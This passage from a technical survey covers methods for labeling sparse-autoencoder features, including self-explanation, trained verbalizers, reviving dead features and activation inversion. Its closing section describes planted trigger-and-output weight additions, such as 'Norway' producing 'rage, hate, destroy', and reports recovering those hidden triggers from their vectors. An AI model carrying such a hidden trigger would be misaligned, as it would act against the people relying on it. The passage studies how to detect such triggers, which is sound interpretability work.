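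Researchers can also use such close pairs to see how far an effect spreads. D-Scope adds a feature's direction only within a chosen region of the image. For one feature, doubling the strength produced no further change in that region but nearly doubled the visible change outside it. D-Scope uses the pairs to measure edits, but it indexes and labels features by the image patches that activate them.

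Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) label features by comparing pairs of images in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. They train an SAE on Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which processes the prompt, and amplify its features during generation. A multimodal model receives the original and steered images and names the attribute that differs. The researchers then check the label on separate images with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Hiramatsu and colleagues use a similar procedure with answers instead of images. Earlier work, such as *One-Step is Enough* (2024), also turned features on and off in an image generator, but its feature visualizations were for people to inspect.

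*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) avoids language-model labels, citing multimodal explainers' mistakes in counting and spatial reasoning, their descriptions of objects that aren't in the picture, and their sensitivity to prompt wording. It instead uses image-recognition tools to find the objects in each generated image and labels a feature by the objects on which it is active. This avoids some errors, but the labels don't describe the feature's effects. Miscounting is a particular concern when an explainer compares paired images. If both images have five birds but the explainer counts four in one, it will report an effect that the feature doesn't have.

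*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) amplifies one of a vision-language model's own visual features while the model describes a blank white image, and uses no separate explainer.

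## Asking a model to name a feature injected into it

The methods described so far use a separate explainer to interpret token lists or steered text. A more direct approach is to insert a feature into a model, ask the model what the feature means, and use its answer as the description. This requires only one model and no text that activates the feature. However, the model will answer fluently whether or not the feature has influenced its answer.

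### Treating the feature as an unknown word

Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, tried this mainly on SAE features in Google's Gemma 2B. They ask the model for the meaning of the word "X" and start its reply, stopping where the definition should begin. At layer 2, they replace the residual-stream vector at the position of "X" with

h_X = s · d

where d is the feature's decoder direction and s is a scale. The model then completes the definition. They call this *self-explanation*. It adapts two earlier methods, SelfIE and Patchscopes, which decode ordinary internal vectors in a similar way.

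Unlike the amplification in earlier sections, the injection affects only one position and happens at layer 2, although the features come from layers 6 and 12. Like the logit lens, the method therefore assumes that a direction means roughly the same thing in different layers.

Asking a model to name an injected feature also produces a definition, which may not match what the feature does in ordinary text. For a hypothetical refusal feature that activates on dangerous requests, the model could reasonably answer "a dangerous request" or "declining to help". The procedure doesn't show whether the answer describes what activates the feature or what the feature makes the model do.

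### Why the scale matters

If the scale is too low, the signal is probably too weak for the model to use, and the model gives contradictory definitions at different scales. If the scale is too high, the definition becomes generic, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". The best scale varies between features.

*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for a Llama feature that responds to event-handling code. Texts were written to fit each definition below, and the last column gives the share that activated the feature.

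| Scale | Definition, shortened | Texts that activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small hill or mound of earth | 0% |
| 2 | A device or system that detects and reports an event | 17% |
| 3 | A formal meeting or announcement | 3% |

All three definitions are fluent and confident, so a reader who had only one of them would have no reason to doubt it.

Kharlapenko and colleagues generate 32 answers per feature, at scales from 0 to 200, and use two measurements to choose among them. The first, *self-similarity*, is the cosine between the feature's direction and the residual stream at the last prompt token in layer 16. It indicates whether the feature's signal has reached the position where the answer begins. But it keeps rising with scale after the answers become generic, so it can't identify the best scale by itself.

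The second measurement is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the first token of the answer, which is low when one token dominates. It often has a local minimum at scales of 30 to 50, near the best answers, and then rises. After normalizing both measurements, they combine them as

score(s) = α · similarity(s) − (1 − α) · entropy(s)

where α is an adjustable weight. A low peak in self-similarity also suggests that the method will fail for that feature, although there are exceptions in both directions.

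One test of self-explanation used half the features of a layer-6 SAE, leaving out those with low peak self-similarity. Llama 70B judged that the answers agreed with existing activation-based labels about 51 percent of the time when given all 32 answers, and 54 percent when given only the three with the best scores.

The researchers then read 100 of the disagreements themselves. Under a lenient standard, the self-explanation alone was correct in 33 cases and the existing label alone in 9. Under a stricter standard, the counts were 20 and 21. The existing labels were a weak comparison because GPT-3.5 had written them from just a few examples.

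The two standards differ mainly over features for specific words. One feature activates most strongly on "compile", and self-explanation gives the word's meaning but not the word. Another activates on words that start with "Char", and its definitions are about gifts or being charming, apparently from "charity" and "charm". To recover the spelling, the researchers ask the model to repeat "X" four times, with the first three copies already filled in. This works to some extent and is a useful second prompt for features that are more about spelling than meaning.

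### Steering a vision encoder with a blank image

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* injects each feature at its own layer. A vision-language model has an encoder that turns an image into vectors and a language model that writes about them. The researchers trained an SAE with 8,192 features on a middle layer of the encoder in Google's Gemma 3, using photographs from the ImageNet collection. To label feature i, they give the model a plain white image and add the feature's direction at every image position j:

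h′_j = h_j + α d_i

The prompt states that the image highlights some visual or semantic element and asks for a one-sentence description of it. The researchers chose the strength α using 500 validation features. Black images and random noise gave similar results to white images.

Here the answer is a fairly direct effect of the feature, because the language model receives the encoder's altered output through its usual path. The conditions are still artificial, since a real image would rarely activate one feature equally everywhere.

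For comparison, the same language model described each feature from the five images that activated it most. One version masked the inactive parts of these images, and the other highlighted the active parts with a heatmap. A hybrid method, *Steering-informed Top-k*, gave the model the same five images and added the feature's direction while the encoder processed them.

The researchers score a description by having an image generator create pictures from it. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a generated picture activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so 0.5 is chance level. They also ran the comparison on a later layer of Gemma 3's encoder and on a second model, InternVL3.

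| Encoder and layer | Steering alone | Top images, masks | Top images, heatmaps | Hybrid, masks | Hybrid, heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle | 0.675 | 0.723 | 0.791 | 0.788 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 3, later | 0.773 | 0.782 | 0.857 | 0.810 | 0.908 |
| InternVL3, middle | 0.655 | 0.768 | 0.775 | 0.823 | 0.833 |

Steering by itself scores lowest in every row. But AUROC measures what activates a feature, so it favors descriptions written from activating images. The study's three other measures also concern activating images, and none tests whether a description predicts how the feature affects the language model's output.

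Steering does better on one of these measures. It uses a segmentation model to find the part of an image that fits the description, then compares that part with the part where the feature is active. In the middle layer of Gemma 3, steering and masked images both scored 0.211. In the later layer, steering scored 0.204, compared with 0.194 for masked images and 0.196 for the hybrid.

Random directions of the same length had an AUROC of about 0.44 on a sample of 1,000 features, compared with 0.69 for the real directions. The descriptions therefore depend on the feature and not just on the prompt. But the prompt can also add content. Given the white image without steering, Gemma 3 27B described a stylized bird in flight, while the 4B and 12B versions correctly described white space. Recording the unsteered answer first helps identify labels that resemble it and may therefore come from the prompt.

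The 27B model nevertheless produced the best labels. With the same encoder, AUROC improved when the 12B language model replaced the 4B one, and improved again with the 27B one. This suggests that label quality is limited partly by the language model's ability to put an unusual input into words, although three models from one family are weak evidence for further gains.

### Background features and the hybrid method

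Describing a feature from its top images can go wrong when the images share something that doesn't activate the feature. For one feature, the top-image method described a bird perched on a branch amid blossoms. Steering described a dense cluster of thin branches with small berries, and the hybrid method gave "Flowering tree branch".

To see how common this is, the researchers took the 300 features where the two methods differed most on the segmentation measure and counted those where steering described a background and the other method described an animal. With heatmaps on Gemma 3, they report this for 47.7 percent of the features when the description came from top images and 38.6 percent with the hybrid. The 47.7 percent doesn't match its printed count of 125, which would be 41.7 percent of 300. InternVL3 had almost the same results, at 41.7 and 39 percent.

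These figures don't measure how often such errors occur across all features, because the researchers selected the most extreme disagreements. Steering's rate of zero also follows from how the errors were counted. The more informative result is that masking everything outside the active region lowered the rate for top images to 7.7 percent on Gemma 3 and 6.3 percent on InternVL3. Most of the errors therefore seem to come from showing the explainer the rest of the picture, and masking prevents many of them without any steering. However, masked images have a lower AUROC than heatmaps on both models.

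The hybrid probably works because adding the direction makes the relevant element stand out from everything else the five images share. Adding steering improved descriptions immediately, while searching more images for the top activations helped little once the pool exceeded about 15,000 images. However, the hybrid needs images that activate the feature, so it loses the blank-image method's main advantage for features that rarely activate.

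Steering can also help check labels from other methods. The researchers measured how similar each feature's steering description was in meaning to its top-image description, then kept only the features above a similarity threshold. As they raised the threshold, the remaining top-image descriptions scored better on every measure except one for Gemma 3. This makes sense because the two methods tend to make different mistakes. But agreement may also select features that are easy to describe, and disagreement doesn't show which label is wrong. The bird example would fail the check because of an error in the top-image description.

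### Training a model to name directions

A model has no particular reason to be good at defining vectors that someone inserts into it, so several groups have trained models for the task. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, fine-tune Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters to name SAE features from their decoder directions. The fixed prompt announces an internal intervention and ends with "The target concept is:". At the feature's own layer, they change the vectors at the last four prompt tokens:

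h′_s = h_s + α · n̄ · v / ‖v‖

Here h_s is the original vector at position s, v is the decoder direction, and n̄ is the average length of the four original vectors. Hiramatsu and colleagues use the same kind of scaling for steering, but this injection is much weaker. With α = 0.2, an injected vector at right angles to the original makes up about 4 percent of the result's squared length. The model then writes a label of up to 15 tokens.

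Meng and colleagues train only the layers after the injection layer. Freezing the others preserves the representation space in which the directions have their meaning. The target answers are labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. Explainers wrote these labels from text that activates the features.

Many of those labels are poor. In a manual check of 200 random features from layer 31 of the 27B model, 155 had no coherent pattern in their top passages, and only 23 of the other 45 had accurate labels. The researchers therefore had a language model rate each label against the passages that activate its feature, and kept only the labels that passed. This left 12,000 to 48,000 training examples per SAE.

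The main test used 1,000 features per SAE that the model hadn't trained on and whose labels had passed a stricter version of the filter. A judge compared each generated label with the Neuronpedia label. The percentages below are rates of agreement after training on 12,000 examples, with the layer in brackets.

| Model | Earliest layer tested | Second | Third | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.6 (7) | 17.1 (13) | 8.6 (17) | 4.2 (22) |
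| Gemma 3 4B | 35.2 (9) | 30.4 (17) | 20.6 (22) | 10.0 (29) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.2 (16) | 39.6 (31) | 37.1 (40) | 20.2 (53) |

At layer 16 of the 27B model, agreement was 1.2 percent without training, 41.3 percent after training on 1,500 examples, and 56.1 percent after training on 48,000. The untrained figure comes from a single prompt and injection strength, so it doesn't contradict the much higher agreement that Kharlapenko and colleagues found when they tried many scales.

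Training also made the strength matter much less. Agreement stayed between 53 and 56 percent for separate versions trained and tested at strengths from 0.1 to 1, but fell to 16 percent at 0.01.

Agreement decreases in later layers, while VocabProj improves. Meng and colleagues suggest that a late injection leaves the model too few layers to turn a direction into a description. Each layer has its own SAE, so late-layer features may also be harder to name. In either case, VocabProj is the safer choice for late layers.

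The agreement rates may overstate how well the model names features in general. The judge accepts a label that is broader or narrower than the reference, or strongly associated with it, and the test features are unusually easy because they all have a clear pattern in their activating text. However, a generated label can be better than the reference. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model wrote "forever", which was the most strongly activating token in every passage. Meng and colleagues trained each version only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

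A trained model can label features from other dictionaries. On a smaller SAE at the same layer, which contributed nothing to the training, agreement was 65.9 percent on that SAE's own test set. For features from another model, the researchers train an *adapter*, A(x) = Wx + b, to map one model's internal vectors to the other's. Only W matters for a feature's direction v, because

A(h + v) − A(h) = Wv

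Using the 27B model to label the 1B model's layer-7 features this way gave 17.4 percent agreement, compared with 14.7 percent for a trained 1B model. For the 4B model's layer-9 features, using the 27B model gave 32.1 percent, compared with 39.4 percent for training the 4B model itself.

In a few selected examples, the answers also combined information from two directions. When Meng and colleagues injected a feature for love and enthusiasm together with one for coffee, the model answered "love of coffee". Reversing a direction changed the label to a related one, such as from "lessons learned" to "lesson plan", but not to its opposite.

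### Which side of the feature the answer describes

SAEVerbalizer needs no activation data to label a new feature, but its training rewards it for reproducing labels that explainers wrote from text that activates each feature. It therefore learns to predict an activation-based label from a feature's direction. That label may not describe the feature's effect on output, even though the model generates it with the feature injected.

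If the feature that activates on business competition and promotes the word "war" has a training label about business rivalry, the model learns to answer "business rivalry", and training penalizes it for answering "war". The quality filter makes this problem worse because it removes features whose activating passages have no common theme. The filter would probably exclude the reputation feature that Paulo and colleagues describe, which has a simple effect but no simple input pattern. The features that most need a label based on their output effects are therefore likely to be missing from the training data.

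*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also starts by training a model on Neuronpedia labels, then improves it using activations as feedback. The model writes six candidate labels for a feature, and another model writes four texts to fit each candidate. A candidate's score is the feature's highest activation in its four texts. He and colleagues then train the first model to prefer a high-scoring candidate over a lower-scoring one, and repeat the process once.

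On the output test for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the resulting labels passed 71 percent of the time and the Neuronpedia labels passed 62.7 percent. For layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 76 and 69.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.7 to 12.7 points for the difference. Training entirely on inputs can thus produce labels that contain a good deal of information about outputs. This fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that a feature's inputs and effects are usually related in subject.

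In other results from the same study, the output score in Gemma 2 9B declined between 70 and 90 percent of the way through the model, while the input score stayed above 80 percent. Choosing from more candidates also produced labels that were better at activating the feature but worse on the output test. He and colleagues suggest that selecting for the highest activation favors narrow labels that lose some of the feature's broader meaning. More training of this kind may therefore lower output scores.

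Pepper and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train only a small function that prepares the direction for injection:

f(h) = αh + b

For Llama 3.1 8B, the trained function has 4,097 adjustable numbers, one for α and 4,096 for b. On Llama 3.3 70B, texts written to fit the labels from a slightly larger version activated the feature 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 48.1 percent without training. Labels of the kind used in training scored 50 percent, or 60.4 percent when each also had five paraphrases. The trained function can produce better labels than the ones it was trained on because their individual errors partly cancel out over thousands of examples. This is an input test, so the result shows only that the labels became better descriptions of what activates the feature.

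The vector b is the same for every feature, yet it accounts for about 85 percent of the improvement in the training objective on one set of SAE features. When Pepper and colleagues applied the trained function to a zero vector, the model still wrote generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that the direction contributed to it. Running a zero vector through the same system would show what the model writes by default.

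A trained model might also do well by recalling the label of a similar feature. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares a trained explainer with a lookup that copies the label of the most similar training feature. On Llama 3.1 8B, the trained explainer scored 76.2 out of 100 for similarity to the reference labels, the lookup scored 58.5, and untrained self-explanation scored 40.1 at the best of five scales. Training added something beyond lookup, but less than the comparison with the untrained model suggests. Meng and colleagues don't report a lookup baseline.

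In a separate task, the same researchers train a model to predict how its output will change when they replace one of its internal vectors with one from a different input. They get the training targets by running the model and measuring the effect. A similar approach could work for feature labels if the targets were summaries of paired normal and amplified text. None of these four projects used such targets for feature labels.

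## Labeling features that rarely or never activate

Activation-based labeling needs passages on which a feature fires, and many features have too few. Rare features seldom fire, and dead features never fire on the sampled text. Both still have a decoder direction, so VocabProj and the other output-side methods can describe what happens when someone adds that direction to the model's activations. It is harder to tell whether the description applies to the model's normal behavior, because the model may never use the feature.

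### How many features are rare or dead

Paulo and colleagues counted activations for SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, using two collections of web and other text, two passage lengths and two dictionary sizes. The percentages are averages per layer.

| Features in the SAE | Text | Passage length | Fired 200 times or fewer | Never fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | 30% | 15% |
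| 131,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 tokens | – | 5% |
| 131,000 | The Pile | 256 tokens | 15% | 1% |
| 16,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | about 10% | – |

Fifteen percent of a 131,000-feature dictionary is almost 20,000 features with no activating text. Switching to The Pile, which is closer to the text these SAEs were trained on, leaves only about 1,300, so most of the features that seemed dead in the first row do activate on the right text. Longer passages also activated more features, presumably because some respond to patterns that take more than 256 tokens to develop. The smaller dictionary has fewer rare features, so Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger one learned more features specific to its training data.

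Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that up to 29 percent of the features in some Gemma 2 SAEs were dead according to Neuronpedia. They describe Neuronpedia's sample as 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens, which is small for this purpose. If a feature fires at random moments with an average rate of r per token, the chance that it never fires in n tokens is

P(no activation) = exp(−rn)

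A feature that fires on average once per ten million tokens has a 73 percent chance of never firing in a sample of 3.2 million tokens, and so appearing dead. In a sample of 60 million tokens, the chance falls to 0.2 percent. Real activations cluster in a few documents, so the chance of missing a feature is higher than these figures suggest.

A larger sample of text can activate nearly all of the features that seem dead in a smaller one. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) ran 60.8 million tokens through Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, and only 2 of the 2,000 features it had sampled from a 131,000-feature SAE never fired.

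*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) reports much higher figures. It studies *sensitivity*, the probability that a feature activates on text similar to its known activating examples, in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. Tian and colleagues excluded 51 percent of features from SAEs with 65,000 features and 79 percent from those with a million. They excluded features with fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens, as well as features that activated on fewer than 90 percent of their examples after these were cut to ten tokens on each side of the activating token.

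Some of the excluded features may fire often but depend on earlier text, so the 79 percent is not a count of rare features. These features have enough examples for a label, but a short test prompt may not activate them.

### Rare, dataset-dependent and untrained features

A feature can be silent because it responds to something rare, such as a particular chemical compound, in which case more text will eventually activate it. It may instead respond to something common in the SAE's training data but absent from the sample, such as a programming language or a document format. Activating it then requires different text, and sometimes longer passages. Paulo and colleagues' comparison suggests that many of their silent features were of this second kind.

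A third feature may have learned nothing. SAE training adjusts the decoder directions to reduce the error between the model's vector x and the reconstruction x̂. For the squared error L = ‖x − x̂‖², the gradient for feature i's decoder direction is

∂L/∂d_i = −2 a_i (x − x̂)

When a feature's activation a_i is zero on an example, its decoder vector gets no gradient from that example, and with an ordinary ReLU encoder, neither does its encoder vector. A feature that stops firing early in training can therefore keep the direction it had then, which may be close to its random starting direction. Some training methods are designed to revive such features, but they don't always work.

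VocabProj returns a token list even for an untrained feature. None of the four studies above counts untrained features, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that dead features may not represent anything meaningful.

The best test of whether training changed a feature is to compare its final direction with its starting value, if the SAE's developers kept a copy. A direction that has barely moved doesn't warrant a label. Checking whether the encoder and decoder vectors point the same way is less reliable. In *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025), for example, each encoder vector starts in the same direction as its decoder vector, so the two would agree perfectly for a feature that training never changed.

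### From a direction to candidate inputs

The following workflow begins with more text, because finding real activating passages is often easier than guessing them:

1. Run the model on text like the SAE's training data, in passages as long as those in training. Save every passage that activates the feature.
2. Project the decoder direction onto the vocabulary, or use TokenChange for an early or middle layer. List promoted and suppressed tokens separately, and repeat the procedure for a few random directions.
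3. Draft a label and at least one alternative that fits the same tokens.
4. Write candidate inputs for each label. Include ordinary sentences, longer passages and sentences that contain individual tokens from the list.
5. Run these inputs together with unrelated ones, and record the feature's activation at every token.
6. Change one element of each successful input at a time, then revise the label to fit the results.

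If step 1 finds a few activating passages, the model that writes the candidate inputs should get those passages. In preliminary experiments, Tian and colleagues found that adding an automated description to real examples made the generated text less likely to activate the feature. They thought the descriptions were sometimes too general and imprecise.

If no candidate works, the draft can still describe what the direction does when added to the model. For example, it might be correct that amplifying a feature makes the model discuss games, even if the feature never activates on its own. That description would be useful for steering, but it would not show that the model uses the feature to represent games.

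### The revival experiment

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether output-side evidence could help find text that activates dead features. They sampled 1,850 Gemma 2 2B features that Neuronpedia had classified as dead. They report splitting the sample equally across layers and between SAEs on the residual stream and SAEs on feed-forward layers.

For each feature, Gemini wrote 150 sentences from the output-side descriptions. The researchers also made 1,450 random combinations of tokens from the VocabProj and TokenChange lists, each starting with the *beginning-of-text token*, a marker that normally precedes the model's input text. About 400 of these combinations contained only one listed token, and the other 1,050 contained 2 to 32. The researchers used both promoted and suppressed tokens, since either might be related to what activates the feature. They counted a feature as revived if any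 of the 1,600 prompts activated it.

They report reviving 85 feed-forward features (9.1 percent) and 491 residual-stream features (62 percent), a total of 576, or 31 percent of the 1,850 sampled. The 62 percent doesn't fit an equal split of the sample, because 491 is only 53 percent of 925. If both percentages were right, the groups would contain about 934 and 792 features, or about 1,726 in total. The counts may be right and the denominator wrong, or some features may have been dropped. Either way, the share revived is much higher for residual-stream features than for feed-forward features.

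Most of the successful prompts were simple. Of the revived features, 423 (73 percent) fired on the beginning-of-text token followed by one token from the list. Another 70 (12 percent) fired on a sentence written by Gemini. The other 83 presumably fired only on the longer random combinations.

Dooms and Wilhelm's results may explain the gap between feature types. They found that, in several models, the residual-stream vector at a token stays very similar to the vector the model computes for some single token on its own. The current token's own vector is often nearly the closest match, so one well-chosen token may be enough to activate a residual-stream feature. A feed-forward layer's output doesn't carry the token's embedding forward in the same way, so its features may need more context.

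The clearest success is feature 64628 in a residual-stream SAE at layer 23. The tokens it promotes all relate to games and players, and its VocabProj description is about gaming, with a focus on "players, gameplay, and game mechanics". The prompt that activated it was a line from an imagined design document, with the bold heading "Player Agency" followed by "Choices and consequences, branching narratives."

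Amplifying the feature also produced text about games. With the opening "I think", the lower strength produced text about introducing a game with more than a tutorial, and the higher strength produced text about a badly balanced game. Other continuations mentioned a game update, a football video game and a group of players looking for new friends. One described a night of bowling, which supports the label "games" more than "video games".

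This feature's direction, its effect and one activating sentence all point to the same subject. But the sentence doesn't establish what triggers the feature, which could be "Player", lists of game mechanics, branching stories or bold headings in design documents. Replacing "Player" with "Reader", or keeping the format while changing the subject to cooking, would help distinguish these possibilities.

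### What one activation shows

The revival experiment shows that many features classified as dead can fire. It is much weaker evidence that their labels are right, because one success in 1,600 attempts counted as a revival. Suppose a feature fires on one in 1,000 tokens when each is placed after the beginning-of-text token, regardless of meaning. Then 400 randomly chosen tokens have a 33 percent chance of including at least one that activates the feature. If it fires on one in 200, the chance is 87 percent.

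Gur-Arieh and colleagues report no control with random tokens or with tokens from another feature's list, so we can't tell how many of the 423 features fired because the listed tokens were informative. Those tokens may still be far better than random ones.

Dooms and Wilhelm provide another reason for caution. In a published SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, they found that 76 percent of the features could each be activated by a single token. They attribute this to SAE training, in which short, common sequences of tokens are heavily overrepresented, so many features learn to reconstruct particular tokens. In the SAEs they designed to avoid this, fewer than 5 percent of features activated strongly on a single token.

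A short prompt is thus a good way to make an SAE feature fire, but it doesn't reliably show whether the feature represents a broad concept. A feature that fires on "player" might represent gaming, sports or just that token. Relying on short prompts could also mean missing the features that most need a good label. In the GPT-2 SAE, a minority of features didn't fire on any of 212,000 common sequences of up to six tokens, and Dooms and Wilhelm describe these features as more semantically interesting.

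One-token prompts are also unusual text. In Neuronpedia's sample, at most 25,000 tokens appear directly after the start of a sequence. If a token from the list is common mid-sentence but activates the feature only in first position, the feature may be responding to an effect of that position. The beginning-of-text token is another possible source of error. Paulo and colleagues discarded Gemma's activations on it because they had heard privately that these SAEs were not trained on that token's vectors. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't mention doing the same. Running the beginning-of-text token alone, and placing each token that activates the feature in several ordinary sentences, would check for both problems.

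A feature's failure to activate is also weak evidence. Tian and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write texts similar to each feature's activating examples. Of 1,347 features with high automated interpretability scores, 82 activated on at most half of their new texts, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth. Human raters then judged 62 texts that had failed to activate their features. The raters called 79 percent of these texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 percent of actual activating texts.

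One cause is *feature absorption*, where a general feature fails to activate on some relevant text because a more specific feature activates instead. A feature for mathematics might not activate on algebra if the SAE has a separate algebra feature. If an inactive feature's projected tokens suggest mathematics, a researcher should therefore test it on text from several branches of mathematics before rejecting the label. This matters more in large dictionaries, since average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features but 0.85–0.87 in those with a million.

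### Stronger evidence for a label

The simplest improvement is to compare success rates. Suppose a researcher writes ten new texts that fit the label and ten similar texts on other subjects, and the feature activates on eight of the first group and none of the second. If the label made no difference, all eight activations would fall in the first group by chance about once in 2,800 times. The texts have to be new because the researcher chose the label after seeing how the feature responded to earlier texts.

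Comparison texts should match the candidates in length, format and opening words. For the gaming feature, good comparisons would include kitchen design documents, lists about film plots, and sentences that use "player" to mean a musician. If the sentences about musicians activate the feature, the label is probably wrong, even though texts about games also activate it.

Texts written for other features are an easy additional control. De Schamphelaere and colleagues generated eight texts for each of about 2,000 features and measured every feature's response to all of them. For 91.3 percent of the features, the response was stronger to their own texts than to the 15,992 texts written for others, with a median ratio of 5.3. This comparison doesn't test written labels, but it would also work for sentences based on labels.

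Natural text is better evidence than text written to test the feature. A researcher can use the label to search for real documents on the subject it suggests and check whether the feature activates on them. If it does, the researcher can remove the feature during that activation and see whether the promoted tokens become less likely. If they do, the model was using the direction in the way the label describes. Amplifying an inactive feature can't establish this, because adding almost any large vector will change the output.

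### Generating activating text from a direction

The revival experiment goes from a direction to a label and then to text. *Activation inversion* skips the label. De Schamphelaere and colleagues train a model to receive a direction and write text that makes another model's internal vectors point the same way. For direction v and text x, the score is

s(v, x) = max_t cos(v, h_t(x))

where h_t(x) is the residual-stream vector at token t when the original model reads the text. The maximum means that a single well-aligned token is enough.

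The text generator starts as a copy of Qwen3.6 27B. It first learns to write the text that came before a given internal vector, or text that strongly activates a given SAE feature. In a second stage, it writes its own texts and gets a higher reward when their vectors align better with the target. The reward uses vectors from layer 42 of the original model. The training directions don't need labels, and anyone can check a generated text by running it through the original model. Labels from the trained models in the previous section can't be checked as directly.

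The main SAE test used 512 features from a dictionary that was not used in training. The researchers gave the generator each feature's encoder direction and divided the features into four equal groups by how often they activated on ordinary text. The table's last column compares the strongest activation among eight generated texts with the strongest in ten million tokens of web text.

| How often the feature fires | Fired with 1 text | With 8 texts | With 64 texts | Median strength relative to web text |
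|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest quarter | 50% | 62% | 76% | 0.23 |
| Second quarter | 93% | 97% | 99% | 0.94 |
| Third quarter | 97% | 98% | 99% | 0.92 |
| Most frequent quarter | 93% | 98% | 100% | 0.89 |

Performance drops sharply for the rarest quarter of features and is almost the same for the other three quarters. Even when the generator activates a rare feature, the activation is usually much weaker than the feature's natural peak. In a separate random sample of 1,998 features, eight texts activated 42 percent of those in the rarest tenth, 74 percent in the next tenth, and 91 to 98 percent in the remaining tenths.

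The researchers excluded features that never fired in their 60.8 million tokens. The features that the generator failed to activate had fired a median of 2,760 times, or about 45 times per million tokens. That is more than twice the cutoff Paulo and colleagues used to count rare features, which was 200 activations in ten million tokens. So the results don't show how well inversion would work on features with no known activating text, and the trend with rarity isn't encouraging.

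Another test compared encoder with decoder directions from a dictionary of two million features. The generator had trained on other features from this dictionary. The percentages are for eight generated texts.

| How often the feature fires | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rarest quarter | 18% | 24% |
| Second quarter | 33% | 33% |
| Third quarter | 52% | 58% |
| Most frequent quarter | 79% | 84% |

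The decoder did as well as the encoder or slightly better, which is surprising because the encoder vector determines whether the feature fires. A likely explanation is that the decoder direction is closer to the vectors that occur in the model when the feature is active. The differences are small and reported without confidence intervals, so they don't establish that the decoder is better. But the results do suggest that the direction used for VocabProj is also a reasonable starting point for finding activating text.

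De Schamphelaere and colleagues hypothesize that this larger dictionary's narrower features cause its lower success rates.

### Which features resist inversion

Rarity explains only some of the generator's failures, which also vary with the type of feature. In a sample of 1,953 features, the generator failed on 1.6 percent of those about a topic and 4.5 percent of those about a word. It failed on 25 percent of features for lists and tables, 27 percent for numbers, 34 percent for copying earlier text and 38 percent for templates. VocabProj also has trouble with features that depend on position.

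De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that the direction alone may not give enough information about the context these features need. They gave Claude Opus 5 sixteen passages that activated each feature, without the direction, and asked it to write new examples. With eight attempts, it activated 84.5 percent of the rarest quarter of features, compared with 62.4 percent for the generator on the same features. Generated text can therefore activate these features, but the model writing it needs information about the surrounding text.

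Training the generator further on activating passages for features it had missed didn't help. It activated 26 more features in the random sample but failed to activate 304 that it had activated before.

Generated texts also lead to narrower labels. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 describe features from either 16 generated texts or 16 web passages. A judge recognized 38 percent of new activating passages using the descriptions based on generated texts, and 71 percent using those based on web passages. For the rarest quarter of features, overall detection accuracy was 0.61 with generated texts and 0.77 with web passages, where guessing would score 0.5. Claude refused to describe 31 of the 128 features in this quarter when given generated texts, so the two accuracy scores cover different sets of features.

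In one example, the label based on web passages described verbs for scientific discovery. Nearly all the generated texts described analyses that identified "numerous" or "dozens of" known compounds, and the label based on them described that template. The evidence should therefore include real activating passages when they exist, even if there are only a few.

### Blind tests with known answers

Dead features have no known correct labels, so it is hard to measure how often a method labels them correctly. Artificial directions can help, because researchers know what they built them to represent. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built 334 steering vectors from the average difference between texts with and without a concept, and trained another 119 to make the model express a behavior. A judge received evidence about each vector and chose its meaning from ten candidates, so random guessing would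 score 10 percent.

| Evidence given to the judge | Concept vectors | Behavior vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Eight texts from activation inversion | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Eight texts written by the steered model | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| Summary of the top ten Jacobian-lens tokens | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Eight best matches from ten million tokens of web text | 61.4% | 51.3% |

All three methods that don't search for existing text did much better than the search. This is good evidence that such methods can identify a direction's meaning even when the available text contains no close match. The steered texts had a small advantage, because the researchers chose the steering strength after seeing the judge's results. Every vector also had a clear meaning by design, and choosing from ten candidates is easier than writing a label from scratch.

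A stricter test used 32 small additions to the model's weights. Each had a *read* vector that detected a trigger word and a *write* vector that made the model produce three unrelated words. One responded to "Norway" with "rage, hate, destroy". The generator received only the vectors. At least one of the hidden output words appeared in 85 percent of the texts it generated from the write vectors, and 69 percent of those it generated from the read vectors contained the trigger word. For 16 of the additions, the researchers also searched ten million short passages. The search results contained an output word in 2 percent of cases and the trigger word in 49 percent.

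The researchers tried each vector in both directions and kept the one that gave the better answer, so these rates are upper limits. But when they scored the texts against the wrong addition's words, at most 2 percent of them matched. The method recovered none of the triggers that were three-digit codes, which fits its difficulty with numerical features.

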